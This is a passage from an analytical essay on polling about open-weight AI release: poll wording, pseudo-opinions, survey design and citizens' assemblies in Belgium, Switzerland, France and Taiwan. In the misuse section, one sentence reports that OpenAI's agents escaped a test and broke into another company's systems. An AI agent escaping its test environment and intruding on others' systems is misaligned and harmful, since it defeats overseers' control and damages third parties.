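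Review could still restrict open release in practice. A competent tester would have to assume that users will remove a published model's safeguards, so the same model might pass review for hosted access but fail it for open release. Voters who support review might accept that outcome, but AIPI did not ask them about it.

AIPI's poll wording made no exception for open-weight models, so a voter who preferred mandatory review would probably want it to cover any open model among the most advanced. The White House review plan is voluntary and exempts open models, which is hard to reconcile with that preference.

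### Misuse, guardrails and the off switch

Fear of misuse is more relevant to open weights than a general wish for slower AI progress. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, also found more concern about human misuse than about autonomous AI (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

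Opponents of open release also worry mainly about what people could do with a model once its safeguards are gone. But criminals can misuse hosted models too. The hacking in the news that summer was done by OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, not by strangers misusing published weights. A respondent thinking of that incident could reasonably distrust closed developers as much as open ones.

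Two of AIPI's questions are harder to reconcile with publishing the most powerful models. The first offered a choice between no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity, and mandatory guardrails against extreme risks, such as people using AI to make biological weapons or AI escaping human control. Seventy-eight per cent chose guardrails and 8 per cent chose no regulation. Publishing a model's weights would defeat the guardrail requirement if the model could help someone make such a weapon and users could remove its safeguards. A model without that ability would not raise this problem.

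The other question asked whether there should be "a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 86 per cent agreed. AI Policy Institute explains that people who study control over AI distinguish several kinds of off switch, including limiting access to specialised chips, withdrawing the developer's API access, and cutting the power to a data centre. Withdrawing API access does not work on downloaded weights. A government could still cut the power to a data centre that ran a copy, but it would have to find every copy to be sure of stopping the model. Taken literally, a guaranteed off switch is therefore incompatible with open release of the most powerful AI systems.

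It is less clear that the 86 per cent of voters who supported an off switch meant to rule out open weights. AIPI did not say what kind of switch it meant, and the question, unlike most of its policy questions, did not include an opposing argument. Someone who imagined shutting down a runaway machine would have had no reason to think about downloadable weights. The answers are good evidence that voters want powerful AI to remain stoppable, but AIPI would need to explain how this conflicts with open weights to learn which of the two voters would give up.

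### Security rules and exports

In the same survey, 70 per cent supported requiring developers of powerful models to have strong cybersecurity and 14 per cent opposed it. The stated purpose was to keep foreign governments from "obtaining access to proprietary AI technology". Such a rule protects secrets that a company wants to keep, so a person can support it without objecting when a company chooses to give some of its secrets away through open release.

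Some voters' reasons for supporting the rule may also be reasons to oppose publishing model weights. Someone who wants security because a model would be dangerous in a foreign government's hands should worry just as much if the developer publishes it, while someone who wants to protect American companies from theft need not object to publication. The question mentioned both national security and American innovation, so the 70 per cent probably includes people of both kinds, in unknown proportions.

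In June, AIPI asked a question somewhat more relevant to open weights, about restrictions on "the sharing of AI software and hardware" with China, Russia and other adversaries. 64 per cent were in favour and 16 per cent against. People in those countries could also download openly released weights, but some respondents in the earlier May survey supported an export ban without opposing open release.

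### Distrust of AI companies

Most people polled also distrust the companies that would keep the weights. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters, in which 70 per cent distrusted the companies to give safety enough priority and 12 per cent trusted them. Demand Progress, which campaigns against attempts to block state AI laws, also found that 78 per cent thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) gives the wording of that question.

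Many people also fear concentrated power. In the FLI survey, 65 per cent considered "concentration of power in whoever creates technology" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The share was 75 per cent among people who knew most about AI's abilities and 48 per cent among those who knew least.

A supporter of open weights can use these answers to argue for publication, which would let outsiders examine and run a model without depending on its maker. Restriction would leave control with companies that most people distrust. But distrust can also count against publication, because a voter who doubts that a company cares enough about safety has little reason to believe the company when it says a model is safe to publish. And FLI's respondents were rating a reason not to build the technology, which is different from a reason to distribute it.

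AIPI's May survey comes closest to testing the argument that open-sourcing AI guards against concentrated power. Only 15 per cent of respondents favoured open-sourcing after reading that argument alongside a warning about biological weapons. The argument may be more persuasive alone, but it seems to produce little support for openness when paired with a frightening risk.

Distrust is better evidence about who should decide. When FLI asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, national government agencies a close second, independent scientific organisations third and technology companies fourth. Bryson Gillette reports that the group that knew least about AI ranked technology companies first.

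Whom people choose to oversee AI depends partly on the options a poll offers. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). The reported options did not include a scientific body or a federal agency. AIPI offered only two options for who should lead on safety standards, and 62 per cent chose the federal government while 24 per cent chose the companies. These results make it doubtful that most Americans would want a developer to decide alone whether to publish a powerful model. They provide little evidence about what a different decision-maker should choose.

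### Competition with China

Many Americans want the United States to compete with China on AI, but most put safety first when asked to choose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI development, while 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all. In a CBS News poll in September, most respondents thought the country needed to develop AI faster than China. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 per cent put safe and responsible development first and 23 per cent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

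Change Research, a polling company, got a similar result when it named China in the trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters the company surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation, even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. A majority in the company's survey a year earlier had also wanted to maintain that lead.

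A voter with both goals could favour either guarding American weights or publishing them as an alternative to Chinese ones. Beliefs about which country is ahead in AI also matter. Thirty-six per cent of Pew's respondents thought China was more advanced, and 12 per cent thought the United States was. People who think China is ahead may see less to lose from publishing American weights, or more reason to protect whatever advantages remain.

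The answers to AIPI's question on priorities come closest to supporting restriction. Seventy-one per cent chose denying powerful AI to America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, while 17 per cent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Letting anyone in the world download a powerful model is hard to reconcile with the first goal in the majority's choice, but it is compatible with the second, since a country might gain an advantage by having everyone else build on its software. Because AIPI combined the two goals in one option, nobody can tell how many people would have chosen either alone.

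### From general answers to a direct one

Two of AIPI's older surveys included both a general question about priorities and a direct question about open-sourcing, so they allow a rough check on inferring views about open weights from general concern about AI. In September 2023, 65 per cent of voters gave priority to keeping AI from bad actors, but 47 per cent opposed open-sourcing powerful models. Even if every opponent was among the 65 per cent, 18 per cent of all voters, or more than a quarter of those who put bad actors first, did not oppose open release. In the May survey, the figures were 66 and 56 per cent, so at least 10 per cent of respondents held the same combination of views. Many of these people were probably undecided. Both times, the general question correctly indicated the direction of opinion but overstated how many people opposed open release.

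The June 2026 survey gives a further reason to ask directly and to offer more than two options. The AI Policy Institute found that 63 per cent of voters preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful systems to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred it to mandatory guardrails. At least 42 per cent of voters therefore chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Support for banning new local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 per cent, when the alternative was regulated rather than unregulated data centres.

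Some of the 56 per cent who answered no to AIPI's direct question may likewise have been rejecting publication without safeguards, and they might accept it after mandatory tests. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between immediate publication, publication after testing, and hosted access only.

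## Whether respondents have a settled view on model weights

A poll offering those three choices would be an improvement, but few people have had reason to think about model weights, so many respondents would have no view until they were asked. Survey researchers call answers given in this way pseudo-opinions, and they could account for a large share of the results on open release.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

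The political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to the problem in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, explains why Converse did not believe that people had changed their minds. The totals for and against hardly moved, so changes in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should build up over time.

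Converse proposed that some respondents had a fixed opinion, while the rest had none and picked a side at random each time, often to hide their ignorance or to oblige the interviewer. If that was right, everyone who switched sides between the first two interviews had been guessing, and their third answer should be unrelated to their second. On one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the results fitted this model almost perfectly. Converse estimated that less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The other questions fitted less well, which he put down to a few people who had really changed their minds.

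Critics reanalysed the same interviews and blamed the questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people had stable attitudes which vaguely worded questions measured badly. Converse had some evidence against this, because people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers to the same questions. Smith concluded that many people fall somewhere between having an attitude and having none, with no sharp line separating the two. In polls on open release, a respondent may likewise have no view, or may have one that a question about "powerful AI models" is too vague to capture.

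George Bishop and colleagues tested the problem more directly by asking people in the Cincinnati area about a law that did not exist, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and 33 per cent took a side. The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) credits Bishop with calling such answers "pseudo-opinions". When interviewers first gave people a chance to say they had no opinion, only about one in ten took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found much the same using two real but very obscure bills, on which 26 to 31 per cent of a national sample gave an opinion.

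Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, repeated the experiment in Britain. Fifteen per cent of respondents supported or opposed a fictitious Monetary Control Bill, and 11 per cent a fictitious Agricultural Trade Bill. These shares are lower than Bishop's, probably because respondents could also choose "neither support nor oppose", which about a fifth to a quarter did. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to take a side, but those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to, especially if the interviewer had just asked about their interest.

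Labour supporters were more likely than others to favour the agricultural bill, so the answers were not simply the random guesses Converse had supposed. Sturgis and Smith suspect that these supporters took the bill to be about aid and debt in poor countries. People often work out what an unfamiliar proposal probably means and then apply opinions they already have. Answers about open-source AI could likewise come from people's feelings about software, large companies or China.

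### What people know about open-weight AI

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) simplified its 2023 question because it expected most respondents not to know the term "weights". This was reasonable, but AIPI did not report testing it. Using a more familiar word makes a question easier to answer, which can hide how many people have never considered the subject. In a 1956 study that Smith describes, between 14 and 47 per cent of people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion anyway.

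No published survey appears to have measured how many people know what an open-weight model is, or how it differs from a free chatbot. The available surveys measure broader awareness of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of American adults had heard at least a little about AI by February 2026, and 48 per cent had heard a lot, up from 26 per cent in 2022. But when Pew asked what technology first came to mind, only 6 per cent named generative AI or language models, while 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

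The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave respondents a 16-item quiz about what AI can already do. Twenty-four per cent got at least 12 items right, 61 per cent got between 8 and 11, and 15 per cent got fewer than 8. In March 2026, Caltech (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which of ten technology and AI companies they had heard of. A person could score well on the quiz and recognise all ten companies without knowing that some companies let people download their models and others do not.

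After polling 2,444 American adults on AI risk, the research organisation Rethink Priorities said in April 2023 that the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents, and that more work was needed to make sure its questions drew out "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". It had begun a separate project to learn how people think about such questions. In the same poll, 72 per cent said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, which suggests that many of the strong opinions in AI polls are about something people seldom think about.

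AIPI's direct question is still better than one about an invented law. Because the May survey included a definition and an argument from each side, many who answered no probably understood roughly what they were rejecting. But respondents new to the subject were reacting to a single paragraph, and might have answered differently if it had been written differently.

Some of the 29 per cent who were unsure may have had a view. Interviewers in the 1956 and 1960 election surveys recorded people who said "it depends" separately from people who had no opinion. Smith calculates that those who said "it depends" made up 34 per cent of the people who took no side in 1956 and 41 per cent in 1960. "It depends" is a sensible answer to a question about open release, since much depends on what the model can do.

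### How wording can change the answer

Polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, provide the best evidence of how far wording can move answers on AI policy. The bill would have placed safety requirements on developers of large models, and some opponents argued that it would harm open-source AI. Several organisations polled on it within a few months of one another.

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce used in its campaign against the bill. Respondents read that the law would create a new state agency, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following the orders of "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. They read no argument in favour of the bill, and 28 per cent supported it.

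A month later, AIPI wrote a question with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full text of the question. Respondents read that opponents feared the bill would centralise power in the industry and harm open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. They then read that supporters feared future models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This time 62 per cent supported the bill.

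Organisations that favoured the bill had also found high support. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports 59 per cent support under AIPI's earlier wording. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored the bill, cites 77 per cent support in a California poll earlier that year.

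| California poll, 2024 | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, August | New agency, fines on startups and loss of jobs; no argument in favour | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, July | AIPI's own wording | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Arguments from both sides, including harm to open source | 62% | 25% |
| Economic Security Project Action, earlier in 2024 | No wording in the announcement | 77% | No figure in the announcement |

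About 1,000 likely voters answered each of the August and September polls online, so chance could explain a difference of about 4 points between them, but not the 34-point gap. Public debate in the month between the polls may have changed some minds, but the one-sided description in August is a much more likely cause of most of the gap. A poll's sponsor could probably reverse nearly any majority on an unfamiliar AI policy by describing only the policy's drawbacks.

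The September poll also asked the same respondents three questions about the bill. The original question gave supporters a lead of 37 points. When AIPI asked whose arguments respondents agreed with more, supporters led by 54 to 28 per cent. When it named prominent people and organisations on each side, the lead shrank to 15 points, 48 to 33 per cent, with 19 per cent unsure. The questions differed in more than their arguments, so this was not a true wording experiment, but voters' support for the bill was clearly less firm than the first figure implied.

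Balanced wording does not always change poll results much. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine per cent supported a pause and 13 per cent opposed one. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders and added that others disagreed. It found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, but it also offered a neutral answer, which 20 per cent chose. In another YouGov poll, support stayed between 58 and 61 per cent across three wordings, one of which included a short statement of opposition.

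Results can also differ widely when the wording is almost the same. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 55 per cent favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and found 70 per cent. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster needs a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of one sample receive different versions of a question. Nobody appears to have published one on open-weight models, so researchers mostly have to infer how particular words affect answers on this subject.

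"Open source" is likely to appeal to people who associate it with free software and cooperation, while "anyone can download it" makes people think of strangers. AIPI's May question included both the phrase "open source" and an explanation that "anyone can use and alter" such models, so its results cannot separate the two effects. The wording may strongly affect the answers of people unfamiliar with the subject and have little effect on others.

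Adjectives and descriptions can also suggest an answer. Asking whether companies should publish "dangerous" models assumes that the models are dangerous, which specialists dispute. "Powerful" is milder, but it encourages people to imagine an extreme case. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 per cent of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48 per cent in Rethink Priorities' survey. Rethink Priorities was not sure why the results differed so much, but noted that Monmouth's description might make people more likely to imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities' survey also offered a finer range of answers.

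Offering a "not sure" option in a poll changes the size of a majority even if nobody changes their mind. Smith reports that an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share choosing it by 20 to 25 points. In AIPI's May survey, 56 per cent of respondents opposed open-sourcing, or 79 per cent of those who took a side. Had AIPI removed the "not sure" option, and had the undecided split in the same proportions as everyone else, it could have announced 79 per cent opposition without learning anything more about what the public believed. In July 2024, AIPI (2024) asked Californians about individual parts of SB 1047, and about a fifth were unsure of a provision that 73 per cent supported and 6 per cent opposed.

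A question that names China, terrorists or large technology companies gives people something familiar to react to. Smith lists a focus on a well-known social group as one feature of questions that get consistent answers. But those answers may reflect people's views of the group rather than the policy. The export question in AIPI (2025) gave arguments from both sides, but the case for a ban mentioned China and terrorists. Some people who favoured the ban may mainly have been expressing distrust of China.

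Naming large companies can have the opposite effect and make openness more appealing. In the September 2024 poll, 54 per cent of Californians were more worried about bad actors using AI, and 31 per cent about power being concentrated in "Big Tech and closed-source AI models". In AIPI's two earlier national surveys, which set bad actors against the benefits of AI for everyone, only 22 and 19 per cent chose the benefits. The higher figure in California may reflect opinion there, but it is also what one would expect if the argument for openness is more persuasive when it names companies people already distrust.

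### Values without facts

People can still have a sound basis for an opinion without knowing the details. In Smith's example, a conservative who opposes minimum wages in principle can say no to raising the minimum wage without knowing the current rate, and a liberal who wants to redistribute income can say yes. Similarly, someone who thinks dangerous tools should stay in few hands can oppose open release without knowing what a weight is, and someone who distrusts large companies can support it.

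The polls give the reply some support. Opponents of open-sourcing outnumbered supporters by at least two to one in both of AIPI's full surveys. Opinion leaned towards a pause under every wording described above, and in 2026 majorities favoured oversight in all six of AIPI's questions about it. Such results are hard to explain if most people were choosing at random. A general preference for caution probably explains many of the answers.

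Individuals can change their views even when poll totals hold steady. In Converse's interviews, many people switched sides while the totals barely changed. AIPI questioned different people each time, so nobody knows how many of the respondents who were opposed in 2023 would have given the same answer a month later.

People also need facts to get from their values to a policy. Schuman and Presser asked about the obscure Monetary Control Act, which regulated banks. Some respondents supported it because they wanted lower inflation and mistakenly assumed that the act would curb it. Similarly, a voter who wants to keep dangerous tools from criminals will oppose publishing a model that would help criminals, but has no reason on that ground to oppose one that would not. AIPI supplied the missing fact in its question by telling respondents that opponents believed powerful models could help make biological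 weapons. Voters cannot tell from their values alone whether this is true of a given model.

The values can also conflict. A person may fear misuse but also want a local clinic to be able to keep its records private, and resent the power of large companies. Smith accepts that someone may answer entirely from general principles, but suggests that in an extreme case the answer shows only an attitude to government or spending, not to the policy itself. The polls on open release are therefore better evidence of what people want protected than of which models they would keep private.

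### A better test

A better survey would start with a short description that avoids both "open source" and "dangerous". For example:

> Some companies let people use an AI model only through the company's own computers, where it can see how people use the model and can block them. Other companies publish the model itself, so that people can run it on their own computers, keep their data private and change how it works. The company cannot take those copies back.

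The interviewer would then ask whether the respondent had a view, making clear that many people do not. Those who did could choose immediate publication, publication after independent testing, access for approved researchers only, or use only through the company's computers. A few factual questions would follow, such as whether a company can switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. Asking them earlier might influence the opinions people give. Questions about interest in politics or technology should also come after the opinion question, given what Sturgis and Smith found.

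Suppose that the sample has 2,000 people and that a computer assigns 1,000 at random to each of two versions. Everyone reads the same description. One half then answers a question about releasing models "as open source", and the other a question about letting "anyone download" them. The 95 per cent margin on the difference between two percentages is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving a particular answer in each half, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. If about half of each group gives that answer, this comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 4.4 points. A difference of less than about 4 points could therefore easily be chance. With only 500 people in each half, the margin would be 6.2 points. Even with 1,000, a real effect of 4.4 points would pass the test only about half the time, so a small difference would not prove that the wording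 had no effect.

The same sample could test a second change, such as adding the word "powerful", if the computer assigned it independently of the first. To test more features at once, the pollster could borrow the method of *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which respondents choose between two proposed regulations shown side by side. The proposals differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write them, and whether they apply nationally or internationally. A version for model weights could vary what the model can do, who has tested it and who may download it. The choices would show which of these matters most to people without asking them to approve or reject openness in general.

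Finally, the pollster would interview the same people again a month later, with the wording each person had before. Some answers would match by chance. If the people who take a side split 79 to 21, as in AIPI's May survey, about 67 per cent would give matching answers even if everyone chose at random in those proportions, because 0.79² + 0.21² = 0.67. A match rate of 65 per cent would therefore be no sign of settled opinion. If 90 per cent matched, and if guessers and people with firm views split the same way, about 70 per cent would have a firm view.

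A third interview would help to separate guessing from persuasion. If a serious attack using an open-weight model happened between the first two interviews, many people might change sides for good reason. Most of them should then repeat their new answer in the third, while people who had been guessing would keep switching.

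## Citizens' assemblies and other deliberation on AI

Repeated interviews can show whether people have a settled view on open weights, but they do little to help people form one, which deliberative exercises are meant to do. Governments, universities and non-profits have run several such exercises on AI since 2023. None of those described below is known to have held a vote on publishing weights, though two panels considered closely related subjects.

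### How a mini-public works

A mini-public usually begins with a lottery in two rounds. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) reports that organisers of a Belgian panel posted 16,200 invitations to random addresses across the country. A second draw selected 60 of the 1,170 people who volunteered. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, used a similar process for French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), organisers wrote to 7,000 people. Of the 734 who answered a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend for four days, and 40 took part.

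The second draw corrects for uneven volunteering. Suppose that half the population has a degree but three-quarters of the volunteers do. If organisers give each volunteer without a degree three times a graduate's chance of selection, about half the panel should have degrees. The Swiss organisers weighted their draw by age, sex, education and political position, and the share of graduates fell from 49 per cent of the volunteers to 38 per cent of the assembly.

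But weighting can balance only what organisers measure. More than nine in ten of the people invited in each country did not volunteer, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Before their first session, the Belgian members gave an average score of 4.9 out of 5 to the statement that AI has many useful applications. Small groups also give imprecise estimates of public opinion. Even a perfectly random group of 40 would have a margin of error of more than 15 points in a poll. The Belgian organisers write that their survey figures apply only to the members. They tried instead to include a wider range of people by paying each member 320 euros and arranging child care and interpreters. Only three of the 60 members dropped out.

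After the members meet, they learn about the subject. Organisers try to keep the briefing balanced by inviting speakers who disagree, and sometimes appoint an outside committee to oversee the process, as in Belgium. The Belgian members saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI on their first day and wrote down questions, which experts answered the next morning. The Swiss members heard a lecture on how AI works and then questioned two members of parliament from different parties.

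Most of the discussion takes place in small groups, where a facilitator tries to stop confident speakers from taking over. The groups then report to the full meeting, which narrows the topics. In Switzerland, the members cut eight clusters of issues to five, drafted proposals for each, and voted when they could not agree on which to keep. They edited the final wording together on a large screen. The Belgian members voted on whether to include each of nine messages in their report, and almost all of them approved every one. It is easier to agree on a message like "help people without replacing them" than on whether to publish a model or keep it private.

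### How a deliberative poll measures change

In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants are briefed and hold discussions in a similar way but do not have to agree on a text. Each person fills in the same confidential questionnaire before and after. Ideally, a control group of people who do not attend also fills it in both times, since news or advertising may change opinions in the meantime. Stanford University has run forums of this kind with Meta.

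Suppose that 300 people attend, and that 120 of them (40 per cent) support publishing a model's weights after independent testing. By the end, 60 more people have come round to that view and 24 have abandoned it, so support stands at 156, or 52 per cent. The change is (b − c)/n, where b is the number who moved towards the proposal, c the number who moved away and n the number of participants. Its 95 per cent margin of error is

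1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

which here comes to 5.8 points, on a rise of 12. Suppose that support in a control group of 300 rises by 2 points, with as many people changing sides. The best estimate of the effect of deliberation is then 10 points, but the margin on the difference between the two groups is about 8 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 points to 18.

The Belgian organisers surveyed their panel before and after it met, but reported no control group. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers took this as clear confirmation that citizens' panels transform their members. Changes of that size over two months were probably due in part to the panel, but it is hard to say which part of it mattered. Discussion may have calmed people's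 fears, or the 15 demonstrations may have impressed them. The Swiss members also left with a more favourable view of AI.

Neither result is much evidence of people's views on open release, because someone who has come to trust AI may see less danger in publishing a model, or may feel more comfortable leaving it on its developer's servers.

### Belgium's panel and the missing technology

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union and chose AI as the theme. The 60 members met over three weekends between February and April 2024. They considered how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European institutions and companies should focus on over the next five years. Within those limits they chose their own topics, which included work, health, climate, education and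 defence.

The organisers left out a detailed account of how AI and its components work. They reasoned that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological" and that technical points would soon be out of date. They also avoided opening with a formal presentation of the challenges of AI, because it would have given the panel a ready-made framework. Experts responded to what the members had raised.

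This is a serious answer to the complaint that organisers steer such panels towards the conclusions they want, but it left members poorly prepared to discuss open weights. Someone who does not know that a trained model is a set of files that can be copied has little reason to ask who should be allowed to copy it. Members were free to raise the question, but leaving out the technology made that unlikely.

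The members still touched on several related issues. They warned in their report that "free access to AI technology" makes abuse by unfriendly countries more likely. This could be an objection to publishing weights, but it may equally refer to free chatbots. Elsewhere in the report, access means being able to use AI at all, and the members wanted everyone in Europe to have a right to it.

They also feared that a few companies, most of them outside Europe, could use their power to block services or users. Open weights would offer some protection against that. The members wanted Europe to build its own AI industry, with companies sharing knowledge "as much as possible". However, they meant that several companies should hold this knowledge instead of a few, and they also wanted Europe to protect its knowledge.

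The members also suggested that Europe should be able to force companies to remove AI systems from its market if people misuse them. A company could withdraw a hosted service but not weights that people have already downloaded. For open weights, this proposal conflicts with the panel's wish for protection from companies that cut people off, and nobody asked the members which aim mattered more.

The members said that they had not reached a fully developed view on corporate power and proposed a separate citizens' panel. One member said it was logical that the group had little to say about the economic system, since they were less informed about it.

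### Switzerland's assembly and its briefing on open models

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave a talk whose topics included the issues around open models and Swiss projects in the field. The final report does not record which arguments he presented.

None of the assembly's proposals calls for developers to publish weights or keep them private. This omission is better evidence of members' priorities than the same omission in Belgium, because these members knew that open models existed and still chose other matters, including a federal AI office, retraining, labels for human work and cybercrime. But the format allowed only a few proposals on each of the five issues, and the report does not list the ideas that members discarded.

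One proposal bears on openness. The members asked politicians to secure long-term funding for AI research and development, and gave EPFL, other Swiss universities and "the Apertus project" as examples. Apertus is a language model that Swiss public institutions developed and released with open weights, although the final report does not describe it. Asking for this funding implies some approval of the model. But the members may have valued it for being Swiss and public, and support for one university-built model does not imply support for every powerful model a company might release.

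The proposal also raises the question of who chooses the experts. EPFL's centre organised the assembly and helped pay for it, and one of the centre's professors gave the opening lecture and spoke again on the second day. The members then recommended funding for EPFL and for a project it had helped create. The organisers brought in Demoscan, an association that specialises in such assemblies, to design and run the discussions. In an exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is reassuring about how the staff behaved, but members cannot easily judge what a speaker has left out.

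Swiss citizens might well have proposed funding university research regardless of who briefed them. In the survey that preceded the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. An assembly on open weights would still need some speakers from outside the institutions that build open models and some from outside the companies that sell access to closed ones.

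### Online consultations in France and Taiwan

Before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, a group of French and international organisations ran a much larger public exercise. Unlike a mini-public, it was open to anyone online, so participants were self-selected, as in an open consultation. Between 16 September and 4 November 2024, people posted answers to the question that gives the final report its title, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), and voted on one another's answers. The 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes, or about ten each. Voting on ten short proposals takes a few minutes, whereas the Belgians spent three weekends on their report.

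The organisers grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. None of the 24 is about open source or the release of models. The closest popular idea was to fund research on bias in AI, which included giving researchers independent access to models. A developer can provide that access without publishing the weights. One of the controversial ideas was to make AI free for everyone, and participants were divided over whether to spend money on it. A free chatbot would satisfy that proposal without the release of any weights.

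Participants may have raised openness even though it is absent from these headline ideas. The question was broad enough to allow it, but an idea generally needed about five well-supported proposals to count as popular. If only three people had suggested publishing weights, the suggestion could have been missing from the list even if most voters agreed with it. The report's background essays discuss whether opening up algorithms would improve accountability at the expense of European companies, but the participants did not write those essays.

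The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) included a focus on "open AI models" among its main principles. The organisers had promised to pass the public's ideas to the summit's working groups, but nothing in the public consultation's headline results explains the support for open models. That support may have come from governments or specialists. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* describes a second consultation for experts and civil society, and The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* puts the number of experts at more than 200. The Future Society, a non-profit that led the expert part, called the whole process a landmark and said that no earlier global AI summit had involved so many people in its preparation. That may be true, but the statement's support for open models should not be read as the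 wish of 11,661 citizens.

France held another online consultation in 2025, on how AI could improve people's lives while limiting the risks. The results page, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025), lists 33,922 participants and 102,236 votes. The consultation attracted almost three times as many people as the Paris exercise, but they cast only about three votes each.

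In 2023, Taiwan's digital ministry and the Collective Intelligence Project held what the latter calls an "alignment assembly". They adapted vTaiwan, an existing process for discussing digital policy, to ask how the government should respond to generative AI. The listed topics were copyright, compensation, bias and discrimination, fair use, public services and wider effects on society. The list did not include the release of model weights, although participants could have raised it when discussing wider effects on society. The project's summary does not give the number of participants, how organisers recruited them or what they concluded, so the exercise provides no evidence about Taiwanese views on open weights.

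### The Maryland survey

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper way to inform people before asking their opinion. It puts a briefing and each side's arguments into an online survey that takes about 20 minutes. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that experts from both sides reviewed the text for accuracy and balance, and checked that the arguments were the strongest available. The program surveyed 1,202 American adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

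One proposal would require some AI programs to pass tests run by the government or an independent body before they go into general use. Respondents rated five arguments on each side and then judged the proposal. The full wording is in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against testing | Found it convincing |
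|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, not just react to it | 83% | Caution will hurt innovation and raise costs | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can set standards faster than government | 64% |
| Errors by AI have already done irreversible harm | 84% | Existing law makes companies liable | 62% |
| Companies have used AI against their own customers | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% |
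| Many programs are biased against some groups | 77% | Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

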